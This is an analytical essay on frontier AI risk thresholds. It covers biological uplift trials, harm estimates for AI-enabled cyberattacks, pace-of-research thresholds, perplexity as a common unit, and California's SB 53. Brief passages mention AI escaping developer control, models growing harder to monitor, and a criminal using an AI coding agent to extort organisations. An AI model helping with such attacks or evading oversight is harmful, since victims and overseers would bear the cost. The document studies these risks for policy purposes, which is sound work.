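The lower biological thresholds describe what a person can do with a model's help. Anthropic's applies when a model can "significantly help" people with basic training, and OpenAI's when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". A model's score on a virology exam is only indirect evidence of either. For direct evidence, researchers have to give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups' results. Institutes can test a model's hacking ability without human participants, because most cyber thresholds describe what a model does by itself.

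In the best version of such an uplift trial, chance decides who gets the model. Otherwise the keener participants might choose it, and their success would look like the model's work. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders who don't know who had the model score the results. The usual summary is a ratio:

uplift = average result with the model ÷ average result without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The group without the model normally has internet access, which Anthropic considers the right comparison because the internet is the most accessible alternative.

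*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial of this kind by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The plans were about equally viable (p = 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 64 per cent of the time). With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The models also date from the summer of 2023, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest, although Anterola and colleagues list its result beside GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

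### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

RAND's teams only wrote plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work itself. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested the same question with one model but was too small to give a statistically significant result.

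In a randomized trial from June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the techniques. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters.

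The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to AI more than doubling them.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed about 500 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

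In statistics, a difference is significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as large, while in a safety framework, help is significant if it is large enough to matter. A trial with too few participants can therefore find "no significant difference" even when the help was large enough to matter.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent chance that the true figure is above 1. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people had finished. The same model puts the gain for the whole core sequence at 1.32, not the nearly threefold gain that would come from mistakenly multiplying 1.42 by itself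 for each of the three core tasks.

The AI group also got further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it divides the work differently.

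### Opposite verdicts from the same trial

The three large companies don't give a ratio for "significant" in their lower biological thresholds. Anthropic has set ratios for interpreting its own trials, including 2.8 for one with novices and 2 for one with experts. Suppose "significant" means a doubling.

| What the reader looks at | Result | Verdict if "significant" means doubling |
|---|---|---|
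| Core sequence, observed ratio | 0.79 | not crossed |
| Core sequence, top of the interval | 2.62 | cannot rule out a crossing |
| Typical task, estimated ratio | 1.42 | not crossed |
| Typical task, top of the interval | 2.62 | cannot rule out a crossing |
| Single steps | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 | some help, but no ratio to compare |

OpenAI's wording requires that the assistance "enables" novices to create a known threat. An assessor who stresses "enables" would look at full completion, where the AI group did no better, and conclude that the models had not crossed the threshold. Another assessor, reading the same sentence and results, could stress "meaningful assistance" and point out that novices with AI got further at almost every step.

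Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" doesn't require the person to succeed, so the results for single steps count for more. But its threshold also covers obtaining and deploying a weapon, which the trial left out. At the time of the trial, Anthropic's policy required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so the relevant number is the top of the interval, 2.62. That is more than a doubling but less than the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in its novice trial, so the verdict also depends on which ratio the assessor uses as the cutoff.

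Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which no laboratory trial can measure by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely even if a future trial found a fivefold gain. On that view, a 1.42-fold gain would add much less than 42 per cent to the risk. Whether that increase is "severe" depends on the initial risk, which the trial provides no evidence about.

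A bell curve on a logarithmic scale fits the published figures well. If the uncertainty about a typical task follows that curve, there is about a 13 per cent chance that AI at least doubled success. Whether that is enough for a precautionary verdict depends on the assessor's cut-off.

The trial's models included Claude Opus 4 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. Both already had precautionary verdicts from their developers. The results neither confirm nor refute those verdicts, because participants could switch freely between models. The trial therefore measured what the whole set of models added, while each developer has to reach a verdict on a single model.

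### Anthropic's trials and their lines

Anthropic has run several uplift trials, all based on written work. In the trial behind its precautionary verdict on Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 novices had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports average scores of 25 per cent with the internet alone and 63 per cent with Opus 4, a 2.53-fold uplift. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

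Opus 4 was therefore below the lower line, but Anthropic reasonably considered the result too close to rule out a crossing. The card gives each average as plus or minus 13 points without explaining what that range represents. If it is the spread between participants, the 95 per cent interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the 2.8 line. If it is the uncertainty in the averages, the interval is even wider.

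When the control group averages 25 per cent, even a perfect score with the model is an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached the upper line of 5. Anthropic's alternative line was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible gap was 75.

The better-known figures of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 come from another trial, in which people with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Anthropic used that trial for its higher threshold, which then concerned help to state weapons programmes. Anterola and colleagues list 1.82 next to Anthropic's failure to rule out the novice threshold, but the novice figure was 2.53.

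For the expert trial, Anthropic had specified in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important warning sign. The uplift from Opus 4.5 was just below 2. The group with the model averaged 0.668, so the control group must have averaged about 0.339. If the control group had averaged half a percentage point lower, the uplift would have exceeded 2, and one participant having a bad day could change an average by that much.

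An estimate this close to the threshold can't show which side of it the model is on unless the interval is extremely narrow, and Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic published no intervals. If each group had ten people and their scores varied by 13 points, the interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is also hard to interpret, because both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two. Anthropic correctly compared each model with its own control group, but a model might help more or less when people have longer to work.

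Anthropic called the line conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and because written protocols may not predict laboratory success well. If so, even an uplift of 3 in this trial would not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Participants, baseline and task

How much AI appeared to help novices depended heavily on the task, even among models of the same generation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems and many of the models used in the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The corresponding estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42. A regulator who relied on the computer tasks would conclude that these models gave novices a lot of help,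 while one who relied on the laboratory trial would see modest help or none.

The gap has several plausible causes. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, notes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But the experts who wrote those questions already knew what to ask, whereas novices often didn't and couldn't always tell when an answer was wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

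Better-trained participants might therefore gain more from the same model. The review suggests that people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and check the answers. For their own trial, Gupta and colleagues required biology participants to have passed at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone with a biology degree. Anthropic's threshold gives undergraduate science degrees as its example of a basic background, so this trial would have excluded some of the people it covers.

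The baseline can change the result just as much. The laboratory trial's control group had the internet of 2025 without AI, which is close to DeepMind's baseline and slightly more generous than OpenAI's, the tools of 2021. The system card for Opus 4.5 measures help against the tools of 2023, which include early chatbots. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, has the most generous baseline of these. The company gave novices five hours to write a plan with either its new model Beam or Kimi K3, which was already available, and nobody worked with the internet alone.

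This comparison is useful for deciding whether releasing Beam would make the world more dangerous, but it cannot show whether Beam significantly helps novices. A developer that used no other baseline would allow the risk creep described earlier.

Even when participants, baseline and task are fixed, different measures can lead to different verdicts. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In all four fields, experts rated the instructions in some plans written with the model as highly as an expert teacher's. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over plans written without the model only for radiological weapons. An assessor who judged the plans by the quality of their instructions would have been worried about all four fields.

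They also tested help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. In the improvement test, participants wrote a plan alone on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | internet | attack plan | no significant difference |
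| Anthropic, Opus 4 | novices | internet | acquisition plan | 2.53 times the score |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | people with doctorates | internet | written protocol | 1.97 times the score |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | novices | internet | computer tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | novices | internet | laboratory work | about 1.4 times the success per task, or no gain |
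| Gupta and colleagues | people with some coursework | internet | attack plans | material uplift in one field of four |
| Reflection, Beam | novices | Kimi K3 | written plan | not statistically significant |

### Trials with 2026 models

Newer models may well give more help than those of mid-2025, but the public evidence is still mostly about written work. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, experts in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set a second warning line for Opus 4.5 at 4.5 failures out of a possible 18, and the Mythos Preview result falls below that line if Anthropic kept the same scoring.

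Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. No participant in the virology trial produced a complete protocol, and graders in a separate trial judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. These are good reasons, but they replace a number chosen in advance with a judgement about whether the plans would work.

No completed laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model appears to have been published by mid-November 2026. Reflection reports it is in the early stages of running such trials for more capable models.

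### Why few people can repeat these trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial of this kind for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Cost is part of the reason, but ethical concerns and secrecy are harder to overcome.

An ethical trial has to use a substitute for the dangerous task. Researchers can disagree about how good the substitute is, and repeating the same trial would not settle the disagreement. Hong and colleagues, for example, supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate. A sceptic can argue that a real attacker would face extra obstacles that AI does little to remove. Someone more worried can answer that AI might help with the stages the trial left out, such as finding suppliers.

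Researchers also can't publish everything another team would need to repeat their trials. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the laboratory trial before authorising it. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded Anthropic's acquisition plans with a detailed private rubric, which it has since updated. Anterola and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot replicate Anthropic's trials.

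A team that wants to know the worst a model can do also needs a version without safeguards. For most leading models, only the developer can supply one, so the developer can in effect decide who checks its findings. But researchers can run downloadable models without anyone's permission.

Finally, these trials are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

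## Attempts to put different thresholds on one scale

OpenAI defines its High threshold for cyberattacks by an ability, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by an amount of harm. If the companies won't agree on wording, an outsider might be able to compare the thresholds by converting both to a common unit.

Anterola and colleagues make the most detailed attempt at a common scale. For weapons and cyberattacks, they measure expected harm per year. They build on Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to set capability thresholds from risk estimates, and on Murray and colleagues' 2025 method for making such estimates. An assessor describes some attack scenarios, models each one, and estimates the harm it would do without AI. The assessor then chooses test scores that indicate an AI model's ability, estimates how much that ability adds to the harm, and sums the results.

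### Cyberattacks in dollars

For each type of attack, the calculation is

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor for the release condition, meaning who can access the model and how. The factor is 1 if anyone can sign up to use the model over the internet, lower if access is restricted, and higher if anyone can download the model.

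Take phishing for passwords. They assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10 per cent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for $80 billion in all. A public model as capable as Mythos Preview is assumed to add 20 per cent more attempts, of which 12 per cent succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

They do this for ten types of attack, grouped here into four.

| Type of attack | Existing harm, $ billion a year | Harm added by AI, $ billion a year |
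|---|---|---|
| Password phishing and common malware | 120 | 26.4 |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 150 | 18 |
| Attacks on hardened organisations, software suppliers and infrastructure | 90 | 0.25 |
| Total | 500 | 67.9 |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total.

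The table counts only the extra attempts, which assumes that criminals who were already active gain nothing from the model. That is unlikely. If they also adopted it and reached the success rates that Anterola and colleagues assume for the extra attempts in the first three rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

The number of extra attempts could also be too low. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. If AI agents can run whole attacks, the number of attempts may come to depend on how much computing power criminals can buy rather than on how many criminals there are.

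### Which inputs are guesses

The $500 billion total comes from outside research. It combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with spending on security, and has a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide that total between the ten types of attack, the number of extra attempts, nearly all the success rates and all the release factors. They acknowledge this and call the figures illustrative.

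The exception is the success rate for attacks on large companies. They set it at 0.6 because Mythos Preview completed six out of ten runs of the UK institute's simulated network attack, which has no active defenders. When they instead multiplied estimates for each phase of such an attack, they got 0.084, about a seventh as much, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

Changing the one input taken from a capability test from 0.6 to 0.084 lowers the added harm only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Results for other models confirm that this input has little influence on the total.

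| Model's record in the simulation | Added harm under public access, $ billion a year | Exposure allowed for a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| six completions in ten (Mythos Preview) | 67.9 | 1.5% |
| two in ten (GPT-5.5) | 55.9 | 1.8% |
| none | 49.9 | 2.0% |

A model that cannot finish the simulation is still about 50 times over the limit. Most of the harm comes from phishing, malware and fraud, and those rows don't use any test scores. OpenAI's High threshold, which refers to "reasonably hardened targets", doesn't seem to be about that kind of crime. Meta is an exception among developers, since its 2025 framework had a threshold for large-scale fraud, according to Jackson and colleagues. Nearly any model that helps ordinary criminals is over the limit on this scale, so the scale cannot show where between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview a threshold belongs. Anterola and colleagues base their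 proposed trigger on completed runs of the simulation, and write that it would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

DeepMind's threshold also can't be fully converted, because it is defined as additional expected harm "at severe scale" and DeepMind has not put a number on "severe". An assessor who converts OpenAI's threshold into $56 billion or $68 billion a year still can't tell whether that amount would meet DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold to convert.

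The added harm under public access stays far above $1 billion even if the best-known input, the existing cost of cybercrime, changes. If that cost is $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, the added harm is $13.6 billion, and if it is $1 trillion, the added harm is $135.8 billion. But the total falls to just under $0.8 billion if existing cybercrime costs $100 billion, better defences cancel everything AI adds to the common attacks in the first two rows, and AI adds 2 per cent more attacks on large companies instead of 10. None of these assumptions is absurd, though it is somewhat unlikely that all three hold.

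Jackson and colleagues propose combining such inputs in a Bayesian network instead, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing a message is, how many people receive it and how many fall for it. New evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the others. This would help with a weakness that Anterola and colleagues admit in their own sum, which treats the ten types of attack as separate even though a stolen password is often the first step in a ransomware attack. But a network still needs a number for every link, and those numbers would still be guesses.

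### Leaving out the defenders

A model that can write attacks can also help defenders find flaws first or detect intruders. Anterola and colleagues set this benefit to zero in their main calculation, then test what happens if defenders cancel part of the harm that AI adds to common attacks. Cancelling half of that harm lowers the total from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and cancelling all of it leaves $18.25 billion, mostly from more skilled attacks on large companies. They conclude that defensive use would not bring public access under the limit unless it also reduced the harm from those attacks.

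This test is too hard on the defenders because it counts only the new harm they prevent. A tool that blocks phishing messages also blocks those that people would have sent without AI, and existing attacks cost $500 billion a year on these figures. If defensive uses reduced that by 14 per cent, they would offset the $67.9 billion, but nobody has shown whether they would. The calculation therefore supports the claim that public access to such a model would help attackers a great deal, but it doesn't show whether access would make cybercrime worse overall. DeepMind's threshold presumably depends on that overall effect, since it concerns additional expected harm.

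### The same model under different release conditions

The release factor is the most useful part of the method, because a capability threshold alone doesn't distinguish a model that only staff can use from an equally capable one that anyone can download. Anterola and colleagues calculate the factor by multiplying the share of attackers who can get access by how much of the model's ability they keep, how much they can use it, and how often they escape detection, then adding a term for leaks.

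| Release condition | Factor | Added harm, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| downloadable weights | 2 | 135.8 |
| public access | 1 | 67.9 |
| public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | 39.3 |
| vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| internal use only | about 0 | under 0.01 |

The factor for vetted customers varies because vetting works better against some attackers than others. Vetting is assumed to stop 99 per cent of unskilled criminals, who rarely pass an identity check, but almost no state agencies, which can set up a convincing company.

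If these factors are roughly right, who has access to a model affects the harm much more than the differences between recent models do. Limiting access to vetted customers instead of making the weights downloadable cuts the harm by a factor of more than 400, while going from no completed runs to six in ten raises it by about a third. People could then act sensibly on a verdict that a model has crossed a threshold only if the verdict specified the release conditions.

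But Anterola and colleagues did not measure any of these factors. They estimate that vetted access creates about 0.5 per cent as much exposure as public access, which is within the 1.5 per cent allowed. If vetting leaked a little over three times as much as they assume, exposure would exceed that limit. They therefore treat 1.5 per cent as a target for auditors, who would need to know how often identity checks accept false documents, how often users get round the filters and how often criminals steal accounts. Little of this information is public, and developers may not know their own rates. Anthropic, for example, believed that its filters against biological weapons covered its contractors' platforms during the eleven months when the filters were switched off.

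### Why there is no biological equivalent

In principle the same formula works for biology, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues set up this version but decline to put numbers in it. Researchers can correct estimates for cyberattacks using surveys, complaints to the police and records of breaches. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts would have to imagine the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, with no record of events to check their estimates against.

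A good test could stand in for the missing history, as the network simulation does for cyberattacks. It would need to be unsaturated, meaning that models still score far enough below the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Organisations other than the one running it would need to be able to validate it. It would also have to cover an attack from end to end, since a model that excels at one stage can fail at the next. The next table shows how Anterola and colleagues judge some candidate tests.

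| Indicator | Unsaturated | Independently validated | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | yes | yes | no |
| long written questions about biological threats | no | yes | no |
| questions about laboratory protocols | barely | yes | no |
| Anthropic's test of biological sequence design | yes | no | no |
| Anthropic's uplift trials | not applicable | no | nearly |

No row meets all three conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test comes close. The best models score about 52 per cent on it and experts about 22 per cent, but it covers only practical knowledge for one part of the work. The rating of "nearly" for Anthropic's uplift trials is generous, because participants only wrote plans and protocols. A test that met all three conditions may be impossible to run ethically.

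Anterola and colleagues propose filling the gap with expert judgement. Specialists would estimate how much a model helps at each stage and how uncertain they are. A computer would then draw many combinations of values from those estimates. The floor would apply if the model at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least one in ten combinations (the 90th percentile). Nobody has yet collected the estimates.

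Poor evidence makes a rule of this kind easier to cross. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely by the best estimate, but the interval was so wide that its 90th percentile was about 2.1. In a larger trial with the same central estimate, the interval would have been narrower and the 90th percentile would have stayed below 2. The trial covered only part of the chain, so it could not have triggered the floor, but expert estimates of the other stages would surely be even less precise.

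The formula multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so doubling the chance at the planning stage doubles the overall chance. Anterola and colleagues think instead that gains in planning leave the overall chance unchanged, so they would count only help at the stages where people now get stuck, such as acquiring materials. If planning was already easy without AI, its chance of success could rise only a little, and the formula already reflects that. If the other stages are nearly impossible, the overall chance stays tiny even after doubling, but a floor stated as a ratio doesn't show this. Counting only certain stages may be sensible, but that is a separate judgement that doesn't follow from the formula.

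The structure of the chain matters as much as the estimates. Suppose someone could get through one stage by any of three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. An assessor who modelled only one route would underestimate the overall risk by almost two-thirds. Anterola and colleagues say that experts still disagree about how far the routes can replace one another.

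### Twelve extra months of AI progress

For automated AI research, they give up on harm and use the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. OpenAI's Critical level includes five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several months", which they take to mean three. Progress beyond the normal trend is

extra progress = (pace − 1) × time

so Anthropic's threshold comes to (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months, and OpenAI's to (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months. On this basis Anterola and colleagues describe the two as equivalent in the progress they add.

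However, a model that doubles the pace of progress for a year crosses Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires five times the normal pace. The model could keep this up for five years, putting the field five years ahead of the trend, and still not cross OpenAI's threshold. Two models could therefore produce the same total progress with only one of them crossing it.

| Pace compared with trend | Time to gain 12 extra months | Crosses Anthropic's threshold | Crosses OpenAI's |
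|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 24 months | no | no |
| 2 times | 12 months | yes | no |
| 3 times | 6 months | yes | no |
| 5 times | 3 months | yes | yes |

The equality also depends on how long "several months" is. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold implies 24 extra months of progress. The equality also assumes that the normal pace in 2024 was the same as the average for 2018 to 2024, the period used for Anthropic's threshold. If progress in 2024 was one and a half times as fast as that average, five times the 2024 pace is seven and a half times the average.

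Anterola and colleagues choose OpenAI's version as the common floor because it takes a more capable model to trigger. Any company that has promised to act when the pace doubles has in effect promised to act when it increases fivefold. This makes the floor easy to agree on, but it will bind only companies whose own thresholds are at least as lax.

A company crosses the floor if its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, have risen at five times the old rate over at least three months. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, a gain of 16 points in 134 days. The same gain had taken 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newer pace was 2.66 times the old one (357 ÷ 134).

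The ratio of 2.66 is well below five and well above two. The scores were read off a chart, but even if each were off by a point in the worst direction, the ratio would stay between about 2.1 and 3.4. At 2.66 times the trend, a company gains twelve extra months of progress in a little over seven months. Anthropic might then have to declare a crossing, if AI was plausibly responsible, while still having no obligations under the common floor. In November 2026, Anthropic did declare that it had met its threshold.

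Release dates are another weakness, because a company can choose them. Suppose a model improves on its predecessor at exactly five times the trend rate over three months. If the company uses it internally for another month before release, the same gain is spread over four months and the rate falls to 3.75 times the trend. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date on which staff could first use the model, but usually only the company knows that date.

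### Perplexity and general ability

An index like Epoch's measures general ability. Perplexity is an even more general measure, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes basing shared thresholds partly on it.

A language model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

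perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

As a common unit, perplexity is easier to agree on than "significant help", and developers can calculate it during training, before anyone uses the model. Unlike many exams, it has no ceiling that models reach within a year or two. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, although competitors could learn from it. Companies would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data. They would also need to correct for the different ways their models divide text into tokens, since predicting half a word is easier than predicting a whole one.

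An average over all text can hide large differences in the subjects that matter. Suppose that 1 per cent of the test text is about virology. One model has a perplexity of 10 on everything. Another matches it on the rest but has a perplexity of 5 on virology, a large improvement. Its overall perplexity is 9.93. A regulator who saw only the 10 and the 9.93 would conclude that the models were practically identical.

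Developers could use only virology text, but they would again need a separate measure for each danger, and predicting a paper about viruses is still quite different from helping a novice in a laboratory. Progress can also differ between abilities within one field. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in turning software flaws into attacks, but its lead in finding the flaws was less clear.

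Perplexity also describes only the model, but danger depends on how people use it. Mythos Preview has the same perplexity whether it can use 10 million tokens or 100 million, but no model has finished the simulated network attack with only 10 million. Giving a model better tools or removing its filters would make it more dangerous without changing how well it predicts text.

So a measure of general ability cannot replace dangerous-capability thresholds. It could tell developers when to look for danger, as compute thresholds do now, and would probably do so better, because perplexity reflects improvements in data and training methods as well as increases in compute. OpenAI may intend little more than this. It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on "monitorability", or how well people can follow what a model is doing, and observes that models have become harder to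 monitor as they have grown more capable. A general measure makes more sense for that purpose than it would for virology. The post gives no perplexity value for the first threshold, and Altman, in a message quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law built on five principles, the last of which is "pacing the frontier of AI" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let the authorities block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and would have a qualified government agency set the thresholds, but he does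 not propose specific values for them.

OpenAI's plan suggests a unit but doesn't say who should set the thresholds. Amodei's plan suggests who should set them, but it still needs a unit, both for the thresholds and for another of his principles, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successor. Without a shared unit, two companies could easily disagree about whether a model is "much more capable". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is already trying out a 14-day wait for models that raise the highest level of performance.

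### A floor that is wrong everywhere

If developers did agree on a unit and a minimum but set the minimum at the wrong level, every company would make the same mistake at once, whereas today a company with a stricter policy might catch what the others miss. In a hypothetical example, four companies set their thresholds independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being too lax. The chance that all four are too lax is 0.3⁴, or under 1 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if they share one threshold.

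But a criminal who wants help needs only one lax developer. If each of the four independently has a 30 per cent chance of setting too lax a threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. A shared threshold lowers that to 30 per cent. Different thresholds protect people when the strictest company can stop the harm, for example by discovering a danger and warning the others, but not when the laxest company can cause it alone, which is the usual situation with publicly available models. The 76 per cent figure also assumes that companies set their thresholds independently, which they don't do if they copy one another's frameworks.

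A floor also leaves each company free to be stricter, so in principle it removes no existing protection. But competing companies may all settle on the minimum, since they can defend it in public. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's call for mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

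How strict the floor can be therefore depends on how it is derived. A floor based on what all the companies already accept, like the one for AI research, can be no stricter than the laxest company's policy. A floor based on harm could be stricter than any existing policy, but deriving it requires numbers that are missing for biology and mostly guesses for cyberattacks. Some critics would reject both kinds. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". No safeguards would entitle a company to cross that line, but enforcing the ban would still require a way to measure when a model had reached it.

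## What happens when governments adopt or replace the categories

Governments have set rules before developers have agreed on a common minimum standard. Three American states let each developer set its own thresholds, then penalise it if it breaks its own rules. The European Union names the dangers and lets companies set thresholds for each. The US federal government has set its own secret threshold for cyberattacks.

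### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and the legislature did not set any of those thresholds.

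It did define the catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage and involves a model in one of three ways. The model may give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Or it may escape the control of its developer or user.

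The cyber clause is narrower than the companies' thresholds. It doesn't cover a criminal directing a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, because a human is overseeing the work. OpenAI's High threshold has no such limit. But the definition sets a stricter baseline than some companies do. It excludes information that people can already find in similar form only if they can find it somewhere other than a foundation model (a general model of the kind behind chatbots). A developer therefore can't argue that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, which is the argument that leads to risk creep.

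California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a framework, misleads the public about its risks, fails to report a serious incident or does not follow its own framework. The last of these holds each developer to the threshold it set for itself. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, each of which triples a novice's chance of making a weapon. If one company's framework promised to withhold any model that doubled that chance, and the other's any model that quadrupled it, only the first company has broken the law.

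A developer's lawyers will therefore prefer modest promises. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That should deter quiet rewording, but a developer can still lower its own threshold if it publishes its reasons.

Companies can also have more than one safety framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 that covers cyberattacks, and two months later it dropped cyberattacks from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would misunderstand what California can enforce.

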